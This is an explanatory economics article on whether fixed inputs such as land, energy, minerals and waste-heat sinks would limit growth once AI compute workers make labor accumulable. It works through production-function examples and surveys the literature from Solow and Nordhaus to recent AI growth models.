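# Land, energy and raw materials as limits on growth when labor is made of compute

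## What stays fixed when labor can be built

For two centuries, economic growth has come from more machines, more workers and better ways of using both. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems become able to do the work that people do, the supply of labor will no longer depend on births and schooling, because factories can make more of it. In standard growth models, the economy then grows at ten or more times today's rate. But factories can't make land, sunlight or copper ore, or increase the Earth's capacity to shed heat. Hardly anyone doubts that these things eventually limit growth, but there is disagreement about when.

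### A production function in small numbers

A production function is a formula that gives the quantity of output produced from given quantities of inputs. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) write the simplest version as Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, L is labor and K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment that people have made).

Take an economy of 100 workers. Call what one of them produces in a year one unit, so that output is 100 units, and suppose their machines are worth 300 units. One formula that fits is

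$$Y = 100 \times (K/300)^{1/3} \times (L/100)^{2/3}$$

Double the machines and the workers together and output doubles to 200. Economists call this property constant returns to scale. The usual defense of it is a thought experiment: if one could double the earth, as Trammell and Korinek put it, with all its labor and all its capital, output would presumably double too. (The trouble comes from the earth, which nobody can double.)

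With these exponents, one percent more capital raises output by about a third of a percent, and one percent more labor raises it by about two thirds of a percent. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, so the owners of the machines collect about 33 units a year and the workers about 67. These fractions of total income are called factor shares, and under constant returns they add up to the whole output. Capital's share in developed countries has historically been roughly one third. Labor's share includes wages, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their own work, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026).

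This type of formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, keeps the factor shares constant no matter how much of one input there is relative to the others. This is a convenient assumption, but in real economies the shares can move, depending on how easily one input replaces another.

### Why machines alone run out of steam

Suppose output starts at 100 units a year, and people save 24 percent of it every year and turn it into machines, while the number of workers stays at 100. In the first year they add 24 units to a stock of 300, so capital grows by 8 percent and output by about 2.6 percent. To double output this way, they need eight times as many machines, or 2,400 units. By then they save 48 units a year, which adds only 2 percent to the stock and less than 0.7 percent to output. Returns diminish because each new machine has fewer workers to run it and so adds less than the one before.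 If 4 percent of the machines also wear out each year, growth stops when output reaches about 141 units, because all the saving then goes into replacements.

The American economist Robert Solow built the standard theory of growth on this mechanism. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), he said that a country that permanently raises its saving rate ends up richer and grows faster for a while, but its growth rate does not stay higher. In the long run, output per worker rises only as fast as technology improves. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later version of their survey, puts that growth at about 2 percent a year for the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

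The Soviet Union is the usual example. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that a falling return on additional capital could account for the slowdown in growth between 1950 and 1987, with technology improving at a constant rate throughout. The example illustrates the point well but is shaky evidence, because *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare) identified an error in the statistical work and reported that correcting it changed the results substantially.

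### When output can buy labor

*A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956), the article that founded the theory, included a result that seemed to contradict a theorem about balanced growth that Solow and Paul Samuelson had proved earlier. Solow explained in a footnote that the two were consistent because the theorem let every good help produce every other good, whereas in his model "capital cannot be used to produce labor."

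AI could make that sentence false. A compute worker is an AI system, running on hardware, that does the work of one human worker. For physical jobs, it also needs a robot body or some other machine to control. People can build compute workers out of output, just as they build machines, so labor becomes an accumulable input, meaning one that investment can increase.

If a compute worker costs one unit in the economy of 100 workers, people can divide their savings of 24 units between machines and compute workers, keeping the old proportion of three units of machines per worker. Doubling the economy would cost 400 units, with 300 for machines and 100 for compute workers, so savings of 24 units produce growth of 6 percent. A year later the economy and its savings are both 6 percent bigger, so growth is 6 percent again, and it never slows. Wear of 4 percent a year on both machines and compute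 workers would cut growth to 2 percent, but would not halt it as wear did before.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked through a model of this kind with no technological progress. In it, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if a compute worker costs less than a threshold that depends on the saving rate. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> computing operations per second. At that cost, a saving rate of about 20 percent is enough, which is ordinary by Western standards. The result depends heavily on the guess about the brain. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, the cost is ten times higher, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that such growth then looks unlikely at those hardware prices. They also left out the cost of robots, but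 they expected hardware prices to halve roughly every two and a half years.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reached a more general result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He showed that if AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, meaning computing capacity, and compute keeps growing, then compute ends up doing all the work that growth depends on, and output rises in proportion to compute. People may go on working, and their work adds to output, but it no longer limits its growth.

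Restrepo assumes how fast compute can grow and does not derive it, and physical limits bear on that assumption. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) pointed out that scarce materials may limit growth whatever AI can do. They added that to recover Restrepo's results, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor.

### Four kinds of input that money can't simply multiply

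Solow saw this difficulty in 1956. Assuming constant returns to capital and labor, he wrote, amounts to assuming "no scarce nonaugmentable resource like land." He added in a note that the theory could still serve as long as people could clear new farmland from the wilderness at roughly constant cost. A similar condition applies to the economy of 100 workers, whose formula leaves out land and energy. Its steady 6 percent holds only while the sites, power and raw materials for each new batch of machines and compute workers cost no more than they did for the last. Once they cost more, diminishing returns come back, and their strength depends on how much the scarce input matters to production.

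Inputs can be hard to expand for quite different reasons.

The Earth's land area and the sunlight that falls on it are the same every year, however much anyone invests. Economists call such inputs fixed factors. Investment can make better use of them, through taller buildings or more efficient solar panels, but cannot add to the supply. Using them this year leaves just as much for next year, so these fixed flows limit how large the economy can be at any one time but do not set a date by which growth must end.

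**Exhaustible stocks.** Oil and high-grade copper ore are finite, and their depletion depends on the total ever used, so a faster-growing economy exhausts them sooner. Supplies usually run down gradually, as companies move on to poorer ores, deeper wells and longer hauls, and each ton takes more equipment and energy to produce. Recyclers can recover metals, such as the copper in an old motor, but not fuel that has been burned.

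An economy also needs sinks, or places to put its waste. A familiar one is the atmosphere, which has a limited capacity to take up carbon dioxide. Waste heat is harder to avoid, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate faster. Even a fusion plant, which would emit no carbon, would add heat that the Earth has to radiate away.

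Power lines, mines and chip factories are slow inputs, which means people can build more of them, given enough years. To a company waiting for a grid connection, the shortage looks as hard to get around as any other. The power and chip shortages of the AI boom are largely of this kind.

A delay lowers the growth rate without putting a ceiling on output. An economy might double every year if everything its people paid for were ready for use immediately. If everything took two years to come into use, the same economy would double every two years. That is a large loss, but output would still eventually pass any given level. The same delay would slow an economy growing at 3 percent to about 2.8 percent, which may be why ordinary growth theory can ignore construction times.

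Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, found the same pattern in American industrial data. At the growth rates in his series *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), output would more than double while money was tied up in a two-year building project. Accounting for this delay lowers the calculated growth rate, but growth is still fast. Builders would also have a strong incentive to finish sooner, and Tesla has already built a factory in Shanghai in 168 days.

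The distinction between a delay and a ceiling isn't always clear. A copper shortage, for example, can occur because mines are slow to build or because the ore is running out.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* projects that world output will grow by 3.0 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. Erdil and Besiroglu reserve the term "explosive growth" for rates of 30 percent or more a year. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using today's production methods would grow by about 100 percent a year, doubling annually, if it reinvested everything it made. If people consumed part of the output, doubling would take about two years.

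Growth compounds, so the time to double is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of one plus the growth rate. The other columns use 10 or 100 in place of 2.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Grows tenfold in | Grows a hundredfold in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 78 years | 156 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 17.6 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

If physical limits leave room for the economy to expand a hundredfold, it would reach them in about 156 years growing at 3 percent a year, but in less than seven years growing at 100 percent a year.

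### Early limits or late ones

Exponential growth cannot go on forever, and most of those who expect AI to speed it up say so. They disagree with the sceptics about how much growth would come first.

Some expect limits to slow growth early. The think tank Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that forecasts of 30 percent growth are fragile, because accumulation alone cannot keep growth going if doubling all the accumulable inputs yields even slightly less than double the output. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that advancing technology could make up for much of the shortfall. The essay also cites the historian Ian Morris, who observes that even 3.5 percent growth a year for another century would make the world economy some 30 times larger, which the resources now in use could not support. Morris argues that production would have to change profoundly,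 which is a weaker claim than that growth would stop.

Others think the limits are far off. In the later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek judge that a hard resource constraint is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. They note that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not appreciably rising. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals are spread thinly through much of the crust, and anyone with enough energy could refine them. In an interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder similarly argues that the scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier.

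Erdil and Besiroglu agree, but with less confidence. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the roughly 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, which they interpret as room for a large expansion, though this counts fields and forests as space to build on. From past accelerations, they derive a crude 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. After looking at land, energy and capital one by one, they put the chance substantially lower. They still allow that the fast period might be short and might end before growth reached 30 percent.

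Much of this depends on how one interprets the 5 percent figure. It reflects what resources cost in an economy of today's size, when cheap land and decent ore are still available, so it isn't enough to determine what they would cost in an economy a hundred times larger.

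## How a fixed input brings back diminishing returns

To see what a small share like 5 percent can do to growth, put land into the economy of 100 workers, which grew by a steady 6 percent a year from a starting stock of 400 units of machines and compute workers. Suppose now that landowners collect a tenth of all income (twice the 5 percent, to make the effect easier to see). The formula becomes

$$Y = 100 \times (X/400)^{0.9} \times (T/T_0)^{0.1}$$

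where X is the equipment, always with three units of machines to one compute worker, T is the amount of land, and T<sub>0</sub> is the amount at the start. Nobody can add to the land, so T/T<sub>0</sub> stays at 1.

If people double the equipment to 800 units, output rises to 187 units, not 200. They save 24 percent of that, or 45 units. This is 5.6 percent of 800, so growth falls from 6 percent to 5.6 percent. Growth is 4.8 percent at 4,000 units of equipment and 3 percent, half the original rate, at about 400,000 units.

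Fixed land holds back growth in the same way that a fixed supply of workers stopped growth when the economy could only build more machines. Land slows growth much less, because it earns a tenth of income, whereas workers earned two thirds.

### How quickly growth fades

Call the exponent on the fixed factor γ (gamma) and the level of technology A:

$$Y = A X^{1-\gamma} T^{\gamma}$$

In a competitive market, γ is also the fixed factor's share of income. If people invest a constant fraction s of output, and nothing wears out, X grows by sY a year. Its growth rate g is that amount divided by X:

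$$g = \frac{sY}{X} = sA\left(\frac{T}{X}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With A and T constant, only X changes on the right-hand side. Growth halves when X<sup>γ</sup> doubles, which happens when X grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/γ</sup>.

How long this takes depends on the growth rate itself. A 1 percent rise in X lowers g by γ percent, and X rises at the rate g, so g shrinks at the rate γg. In symbols, dg/dt = −γg². Starting from a rate g<sub>0</sub>, the solution is

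$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + \gamma g_0 t}$$

Growth is down to half when the denominator reaches 2, after 1/(γg<sub>0</sub>) years. The table starts X at 30 percent a year. (The formula treats growth as continuous, so 30 percent here compounds to 35 percent over a full year.)

| γ | Growth of X halves once X has multiplied by | Years until then | Growth of X after a hundredfold expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
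| 0.7 | 2.7 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 32 | 17 | 12% |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 | 33 | 19% |
| 0.05 | about 1 million | 67 | 24% |

The top row is roughly today's economy, in which ordinary labor and land are both fixed. Output grows somewhat more slowly than X, at 1 − γ times X's rate.

Small differences in γ have large effects because it sits in the denominator of an exponent. Halving γ from 0.1 to 0.05 means X expands a millionfold, rather than a thousandfold, before its growth rate halves. The initial growth rate affects only how long this takes. If X initially grew at 100 percent a year, with γ at 0.1, the rate would halve after 10 years instead of 33, but X would still have multiplied a thousandfold by then. The next halving would require another thousandfold expansion and take twice as long.

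Wear would eventually stop the equipment from growing, as it did with machines alone, but the limit would be very high. If γ is 0.1, savings at first add 34 percent a year to the equipment, and wear removes 4 percent a year, growth stops after the equipment has expanded two-billionfold.

The Earth would run out of room long before that. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that land use could grow about a hundredfold and energy use about a thousandfold. They calculate that even if output could not grow without using proportionally more of both, these limits would allow explosive growth as long as the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. The last column of the table is therefore the most useful. With γ at 0.1, a hundredfold expansion takes about 20 years, compared with 15 with no fixed factor, and growth is still 19 percent at the end.

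So a fixed input with a small, constant share of income doesn't slow growth much. Land or energy could stop fast growth early only if its share rose as the economy grew, which happens when other inputs replace it less easily than this equation assumes.

### Adding technical progress

So far A has stood still. Suppose instead that technology improves at a steady rate g<sub>A</sub>. Since people invest a constant fraction of output, output and equipment grow at the same rate in the long run. That rate is the sum of what technology adds and what equipment adds:

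$$g = g_A + (1-\gamma)g \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{g_A}{\gamma}$$

Reinvestment multiplies the effect of better technology. At γ = 0.1, a 1 percent improvement in technology first raises output by 1 percent. Savings rise with output, so equipment eventually rises by 1 percent too, which adds another 0.9 percent to output. Saving from that increase adds 0.81 percent, and so on, for a total gain of 10 percent.

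Technical progress of 1 percent a year therefore supports growth of 1.4 percent a year at γ = 0.7 and 10 percent at γ = 0.1. Removing labor from the fixed inputs is enough to raise growth this much, even if the pace of invention stays the same.

Growth can take many decades to settle at this rate, though. If it starts at 30 percent with γ at 0.1, it is still 19 percent after 33 years and takes 69 years to fall to 15 percent. For the first few decades after automation, the starting rate predicts growth better than g<sub>A</sub>/γ does.

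### Fixed inputs in models of AI growth

Some writers on AI and growth mention fixed inputs only as an eventual limit. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) puts artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) into the standard equations and finds that output soon doubles about once a year. It also says that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit this growth.

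Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), an early formal model, in effect includes a fixed input without naming it. Its exponents are 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. They add up to 0.77, and the 0.23 missing from 1 has the same effect as a fixed factor with γ = 0.23. Hanson wanted diminishing returns so that growth would not accelerate without end. The model also assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Output then grows by 4.3 percent a year before machines can replace workers and by 45 percent a year afterward.

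Nearly all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. With constant prices, Hanson's formula gives long-run growth after automation of 1 percent divided by 0.23, or 4.3 percent again. A fixed factor of that size is enough to prevent the acceleration unless compute workers keep getting cheaper.

Hanson also tried a version in which 5 percent of income still goes to jobs that only people can do. These jobs slow growth much as land does, so output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

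Trammell and Korinek adopt Hanson's type of formula, which falls between the case where other inputs could easily replace natural resources, so that limited resources would not slow growth, and the case where replacement would be difficult and growth would eventually stall. With land's share at 5 percent, automation raises the share of inputs that can be accumulated from 33 to 95 percent, and long-run growth rises about thirteenfold.

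If production needed no land, steadily improving robots would make growth speed up, doubling their numbers in the first year and tripling them in the second. A fixed supply of land makes growth settle at a constant rate instead. Trammell and Korinek call this a technicality when land's share is small, but the difference is serious for human workers. If compute workers can replace people perfectly and technical progress improves only machines, wages fall because more and more workers of both kinds share the same land.

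Derek Lemoine (2025) points out in *Climbing the Energy Ladder* that the literature on AI and growth generally ignores the energy that robots need to run. Lemoine's model includes energy as an input to production, alongside labor and capital, and its results depend on where the energy comes from.

When energy comes from crops and wood, land is the fixed factor, and its exponent, γ, is energy's share of income times land's share in producing energy. If energy earned 10 percent of income and land accounted for half of energy production, γ would be 0.05. Output per person falls if technology improves more slowly than γ times population growth. With population growing at 1 percent a year, progress of only 0.05 percent a year is enough to keep output per person from falling.

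Solar panels can eliminate diminishing returns. In Lemoine's last case, robots and energy make both the panels and more robots. The two stocks can therefore double together, and output per person grows even if technology does not improve. The panels must produce enough energy to cover the replacement of worn panels and robots and leave a surplus. Output still grows more slowly than energy, because in this model people do the rest of the work. If energy earned 10 percent of income and labor 60 percent, output per person would grow at one seventh of the rate of energy per person.

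Panels need land, however, and Lemoine leaves it out of the equations, reasoning that good sites are so plentiful that scarcity may not matter much for a long time. That is reasonable for the first few doublings, but it means the model avoids diminishing returns partly by assuming that land is not scarce.

Other recent models also include physical limits. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, has constraints that include energy and the heat from large-scale computing. Asai and Takayanagi (2026), in *AI Development, Energy Markets, and Macroeconomy*, fitted a model with an energy market to the Japanese economy and made AI 100 times more productive. Output rose to only 2.5 times its initial level, or about 0.2 percent for each 1 percent improvement in AI. Households gained less than that, because the new economy has to invest a larger share of its output. This result is much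 gloomier than Hanson's, but it compares the economy's resting points before and after a single improvement in AI, so it doesn't give a growth rate for an economy that keeps adding compute workers.

In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder treats scarcity as a rising cost. Binder expects mining companies to need two to three times as much equipment per ton of copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings of the economy. More expensive metals lower the growth rate only from about 79 to 77 percent a year, roughly as much as a γ of 0.01 would. Oil and gas are a bigger problem in this model than metals.

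### When ideas outrun the land

All of this takes technical progress as given. But researchers produce that progress, and if compute workers can do research, a growing economy can also speed it up by running more of them.

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) explains the long history of growth as a feedback loop between output and population. World output first grew by more than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3 percent around 1400 and by more than 3 percent shortly after 1900, though the early figures are very rough. For most of that time, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop. AI could restore it, because more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson concludes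 that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

Farmland was scarce for most of this history, and growth sped up anyway. Trammell and Korinek note that the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration with a model that includes a fixed natural resource. The precedent is encouraging, although growth took about seven thousand years to rise from 0.03 to 3 percent.

Whether ideas can offset a fixed factor depends on how r compares with γ, where r is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. Doubling everything that people can build multiplies output by 2<sup>1−γ+r</sup>. If r is greater than γ, output more than doubles and growth speeds up.

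Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, based on a study of American research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, growth would accelerate even if fixed inputs earned 30 percent of income. Trammell and Korinek point out that if fixed inputs became scarcer and their share of income rose, growth would begin to slow only once that share passed r.

### Hammond's objection

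In his Foundation for American Innovation essay on the limits to growth, Samuel Hammond says this assumption makes things far too easy, and compares it to assuming a can opener. Bloom's figure describes research in today's economy, but Hammond expects r to fall toward zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. His example is Qatar, which can draw on a practically unlimited supply of guest workers. He argues that each additional worker there adds very little, and that the poor working conditions reflect this.

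Hammond also doubts that technology improves by a constant percentage. The economist Thomas Philippon has found that it improves by roughly constant amounts, with occasional jumps when something like electricity arrives. If so, g<sub>A</sub> gradually falls, and so does the growth it can support. Hammond still expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only temporarily, and the greater the speedup, the sooner it will end.

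A sceptic might distrust these models because their results can depend on differences in an exponent that are too small for anyone to measure. In one of Hanson's variations, technology improves with experience, and output at first doubles every 16 years. Lowering the exponent on human labor from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate.

The best reply to Hammond's point about diminishing returns is that they may not matter soon. With γ at 0.05, the growth rate halves only after the economy expands a millionfold, so the objection matters for the very distant future but little for the next few decades. The formula also supports Hammond's remark about speed, since a faster start brings the slowdown sooner, though at the same size of economy.

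The Qatar example is weaker. A country that admits more workers without adding machines does get less from each one. In the economy of 100 workers, doubling the workers alone lowers what the last one adds by 21 percent, but the drop is only 7 percent if the machines double too and land earns a tenth of income. Poor working conditions may also have more to do with labor law and bargaining power than with how much the workers produce.

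Hammond also argues that accumulating inputs raises total output but not output per person. This is right when the new workers are people, who consume what they produce. Compute workers need power and spare parts, but the rest of their output is available to humans. Erdil and Besiroglu still see some truth in the objection, because it may be harder to keep improving each person's consumption than to provide the same things to more people. They answer that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without requiring new technology.

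If r does fall to zero, Erdil and Besiroglu can still cite their calculation that assumes no technical progress, in which cheap compute workers are enough for growth of 30 percent. They add that this holds even if about 30 percent of the equipment wears out each year, provided that people save 40 percent of output, as some East Asian countries have done. However, the calculation leaves out land, so they can use it to answer Hammond's point about research but not the question of fixed inputs.

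If land is put back in with γ at 0.1, and growth starts at 30 percent with no technical progress, output still grows by 17 percent a year after a hundredfold expansion. That is below the 30 percent line but more than five times today's rate. Growth would return to ordinary rates early only if γ were several times larger. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that theory alone can't rule this out, since machines and compute workers may be poor replacements for land and energy.

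## When an input is essential: easy and hard substitution

In the economy of 100 workers, under the Cobb-Douglas formula, landowners receive a tenth of income no matter how much equipment people add to the land. If equipment replaces land less easily than it does in that formula, the landowners' share rises as the economy grows, and growth can stop.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose land rents rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If σ is 2, firms use 2 percent less land per machine, so their spending on land falls relative to their spending on equipment. If σ is 0.5, they use only 0.5 percent less, so their relative spending on land rises. If σ is 1, the drop in land use offsets the higher rent,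 and each input's share of spending stays the same.

### The cap on output

The standard formula with a constant elasticity, applied to the same economy, is

$$Y = 100 \times \left[0.9\left(\frac{X}{400}\right)^{\rho} + 0.1\left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} \qquad \text{with} \quad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

As before, X is the equipment (machines and compute workers together) and T is the land. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 are the initial income shares. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula.

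If the land stays fixed while the equipment grows without limit, output also grows without limit when σ is above 1, because ρ is then positive. Land is useful in this case but not essential. At σ = 2, an economy that lost all its land would produce 81 units instead of 100.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the equipment term shrinks toward zero as X grows. Only the land term remains, and it sets a ceiling. With γ for land's starting share, the ceiling is

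$$\frac{Y_{\max}}{Y_0} = \left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

For a starting share of 10 percent, output can never exceed its starting level times 10 raised to the power σ/(1−σ), however many compute workers are added. The power is 4 when σ is 0.8, for a cap of 10,000 times the starting level. It is 1 when σ is 0.5, for a cap of 10 times, and one third when σ is 0.25, for a cap of about 2.2 times.

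The table shows the economy after its equipment has grown a hundredfold. Equipment grows by 30 percent a year at the start, people save a constant fraction of output, and nothing wears out.

| σ | Output, compared with the start | Output growth per year | Land's share of income | Cap on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 times | 25% | 1% | none |
| 1 | 63 times | 17% | 10% | none |
| 0.8 | 46 times | 10% | 26% | 10,000 times |
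| 0.5 | 9.2 times | 0.2% | 92% | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 2.2 times | almost 0 | almost 100% | 2.2 times |

At σ = 0.8 the cap hardly matters, because getting even halfway to it would take about five million times as much equipment. At σ = 0.5 fast growth ends before the economy reaches ten times its original size. Starting with a smaller land share also raises the cap much less when substitution is hard. Halving the share to 5 percent raises the economy's cap from 10,000 to 160,000 times its original size at σ = 0.8, but only from 2.2 to 2.7 times at σ = 0.25.

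Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, calls an input essential if every unit of output needs a positive minimum of it, however much of the other inputs people use. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant, this is true exactly when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, for example, a unit of output always needs at least a tenth of the land it needs today. Many economists use the word more loosely, for any input without which output would be zero. By that definition land is also essential at σ = 1, even though the amount needed per unit of output can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

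### Who would receive the income

With land fixed and σ at 0.5, land's share of income rises in proportion to output. Landowners start with 10 of the 100 units of output. When equipment has grown ninefold, output is 500 units and landowners collect half of it. When equipment has grown a hundredfold, output is 917 units and they collect 842. The owners of the machines and compute workers then get 76, less than the 90 they earned with a hundredth of the equipment.

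"Land" here means whatever input is scarce. The income might go to owners of sites for solar panels, holders of mineral rights, or a government that owns or taxes either. A company with millions of compute workers would pay most of its revenue to these owners unless it had already bought the scarce input.

Investors would probably stop adding equipment well before this point. A unit of equipment that earned 0.22 units a year at the start earns less than 0.002 after the hundredfold expansion, which wouldn't cover even slight wear. Assuming that people keep saving a constant fraction of output therefore tends to overstate growth.

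### What raises the cap

If people learn to get twice as much use from each acre, the economy behaves as though it had twice the land. Write B for this efficiency, starting at 1, and replace T with BT in the formula. The cap is then

$$\frac{Y_{\max}}{Y_0} = B \times \frac{T}{T_0} \times \left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

so it rises in proportion to B. At σ = 0.5, doubling the efficiency of land use raises the cap from 10 to 20 times today's output.

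Increasing the supply of the scarce input also raises the cap on output, so a low σ is less worrying for scarce inputs whose supply can still grow. If energy use grew a thousandfold, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it could, a cap of 2.2 times would rise to about 2,200 times. The elasticity determines how far output can outgrow the energy supply. If that margin is small, the energy supply has to grow nearly as fast as the economy.

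Cheaper chips and better robots do not raise the cap, because they have the same effect as adding equipment. Even an improvement that makes every input more productive achieves less than it would at σ = 1. Reinvesting the gains multiplies the improvement tenfold when landowners collect 10 percent of all income, but only twofold when they collect half, and it adds almost nothing near the cap.

Substitution isn't necessarily easy just because natural resources earn a small share of income and the share isn't rising. Groth's lecture notes, *Natural resources and economic growth* (2015), point out that this record is also compatible with a σ below 1, provided that resource-saving technology has improved quickly enough to offset growing scarcity. If that is what happened, an economy that suddenly grew ten times faster would need resource-saving inventions to arrive much faster as well.

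### Nordhaus's lethal conditions

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study sponsored by the Club of Rome, forecast that growth would end within a century. A sequel followed in 1992. Nordhaus criticized both books, but also showed that an ordinary growth model could produce their results under four "lethal conditions", all of which assume that neither general nor resource-saving technology improves.

Two of them concern essential inputs. If natural resources are essential and their use is shrinking, their share of income tends toward 1, and output ends up shrinking at the same rate as resource use. If land is essential for producing food, land's share tends toward 1 instead. Output then stops growing, and output per person falls as fast as the population rises. (The other two conditions involve a population that grows with income and pollution that builds up to a catastrophic level.)

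Compute workers would change the second outcome, because they add to the workforce without adding to the human population. If that population were stable, output per person would level off instead of falling, and it would level off sooner because the equipment would accumulate faster.

Nordhaus then reversed the pessimistic result by changing two assumptions. With σ equal to 1, output per person rises indefinitely if technology improves by more than about a quarter of a percent a year. Both results are mathematically sound, so the mathematics does not rule out the pessimistic scenario, and Nordhaus concluded that the dispute is "ultimately an empirical matter".

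Nordhaus wrote, "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". A high price encourages people to look for substitutes, but even in a well-functioning market they will find them only if substitutes are physically possible.

### Living on a shrinking stock

The amount of land stays the same, but an exhaustible stock such as oil shrinks as people use it, so annual use must eventually fall toward zero. In 1974 Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal published models to examine whether capital could make up for this decline. Solow had taken up the question after being, in his words, "suckered into reading" *The Limits to Growth*, according to Couix's history of the controversy, *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production* (2019).

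Solow set aside two cases as too easy. If people can produce things without the resource, its exhaustion is no great problem. If each barrel can only ever support a limited amount of output, a finite stock supports a finite total, and no level of consumption can last forever. The interesting case lies between them, where production needs some of the resource but the output from each barrel has no upper limit. Within the constant-elasticity family, only σ = 1 fits, so Solow used the Cobb-Douglas formula

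$$Y = K^{\alpha} R^{\beta} L^{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

where R is the amount of the resource used in a year. With a constant population and no technical progress, Solow found that consumption can stay level forever if α is greater than β, meaning that capital earns a larger share of income than the resource.

Suppose people invest the same amount each year, so that capital, K, grows linearly. To keep output constant, yearly resource use, R, must then fall in proportion to K<sup>−α/β</sup>. In the long run, R therefore falls in proportion to t<sup>−α/β</sup>, where t is time, and its total over all future years is finite only if α/β is greater than 1.

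In one example economy, capital earns 30 percent of income and oil earns 5 percent. Capital starts out worth three years of output and never wears out, and people invest 5 percent of output every year. After 60 years, capital has doubled, and the economy produces the same output with one sixty-fourth of the oil it used at the start. Its oil use over the whole of the future adds up to only 12 years of use at the original rate.

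If people can build compute workers, the condition is even easier to meet. When machines and compute workers together earn 95 percent of income and the resource earns 5 percent, the ratio of the two shares is 19, and it only has to exceed 1.

Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, considered technical progress, capital accumulation and returns to scale as forces that could offset a shrinking resource. In one version, population grows at a steady rate n and technology improves at a rate λ, and consumption per person can stay level if λ is greater than β times n. Lemoine derived the same kind of condition for land.

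Dasgupta and Heal modeled a different escape, in which someone discovers a lasting source of energy, which economists call a backstop technology, and the old fuel stops being essential. Nobody in the model knows when the discovery will come, and the wait could be long. In a later book chapter, *Production with Exhaustible Resources* (1980), they wrote that one can define an essential resource precisely, but it is hard to judge whether a particular resource is essential.

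These optimistic conclusions depend on σ being at least 1. If σ is lower and technology does not improve, consumption must eventually decline, as Hamilton also concluded in *Sustainable Development, the Hartwick Rule and Optimal Growth*. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the resource starts with 10 percent of income. Each unit of the resource can then never support more than ten times as much output as it does today, so a stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use can support at most 1,000 years of output at today's level. An economy growing at 3 percent a year would produce that much in about 116 years, and one growing at 30 percent in about 21.

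### The objection from physics

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who wanted to rebuild the theory of production on thermodynamics, thought the 1974 models were physically impossible. His former student Herman Daly revived the criticism in 1997. Their argument, as Couix reconstructs it, goes roughly as follows:

1. Production uses energy to turn some materials into others. Workers and machines carry out this transformation, but they are not what the product is made of.
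2. Nobody can create matter or energy, so a product can't weigh more than the materials that went into it. There are also limits to how efficiently people can convert energy from one form to another.
3. Additional workers and machines can reduce waste, but once there is no waste left to cut, more output requires more matter and energy.
4. Output per unit of resources therefore has an upper limit, and σ cannot stay at 1 when resources become extremely scarce relative to equipment.

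Daly illustrated the point with a cake. If baking followed the Cobb-Douglas formula, a cook would need some flour and eggs, but could bake a cake a thousand times bigger from the same ingredients by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens.

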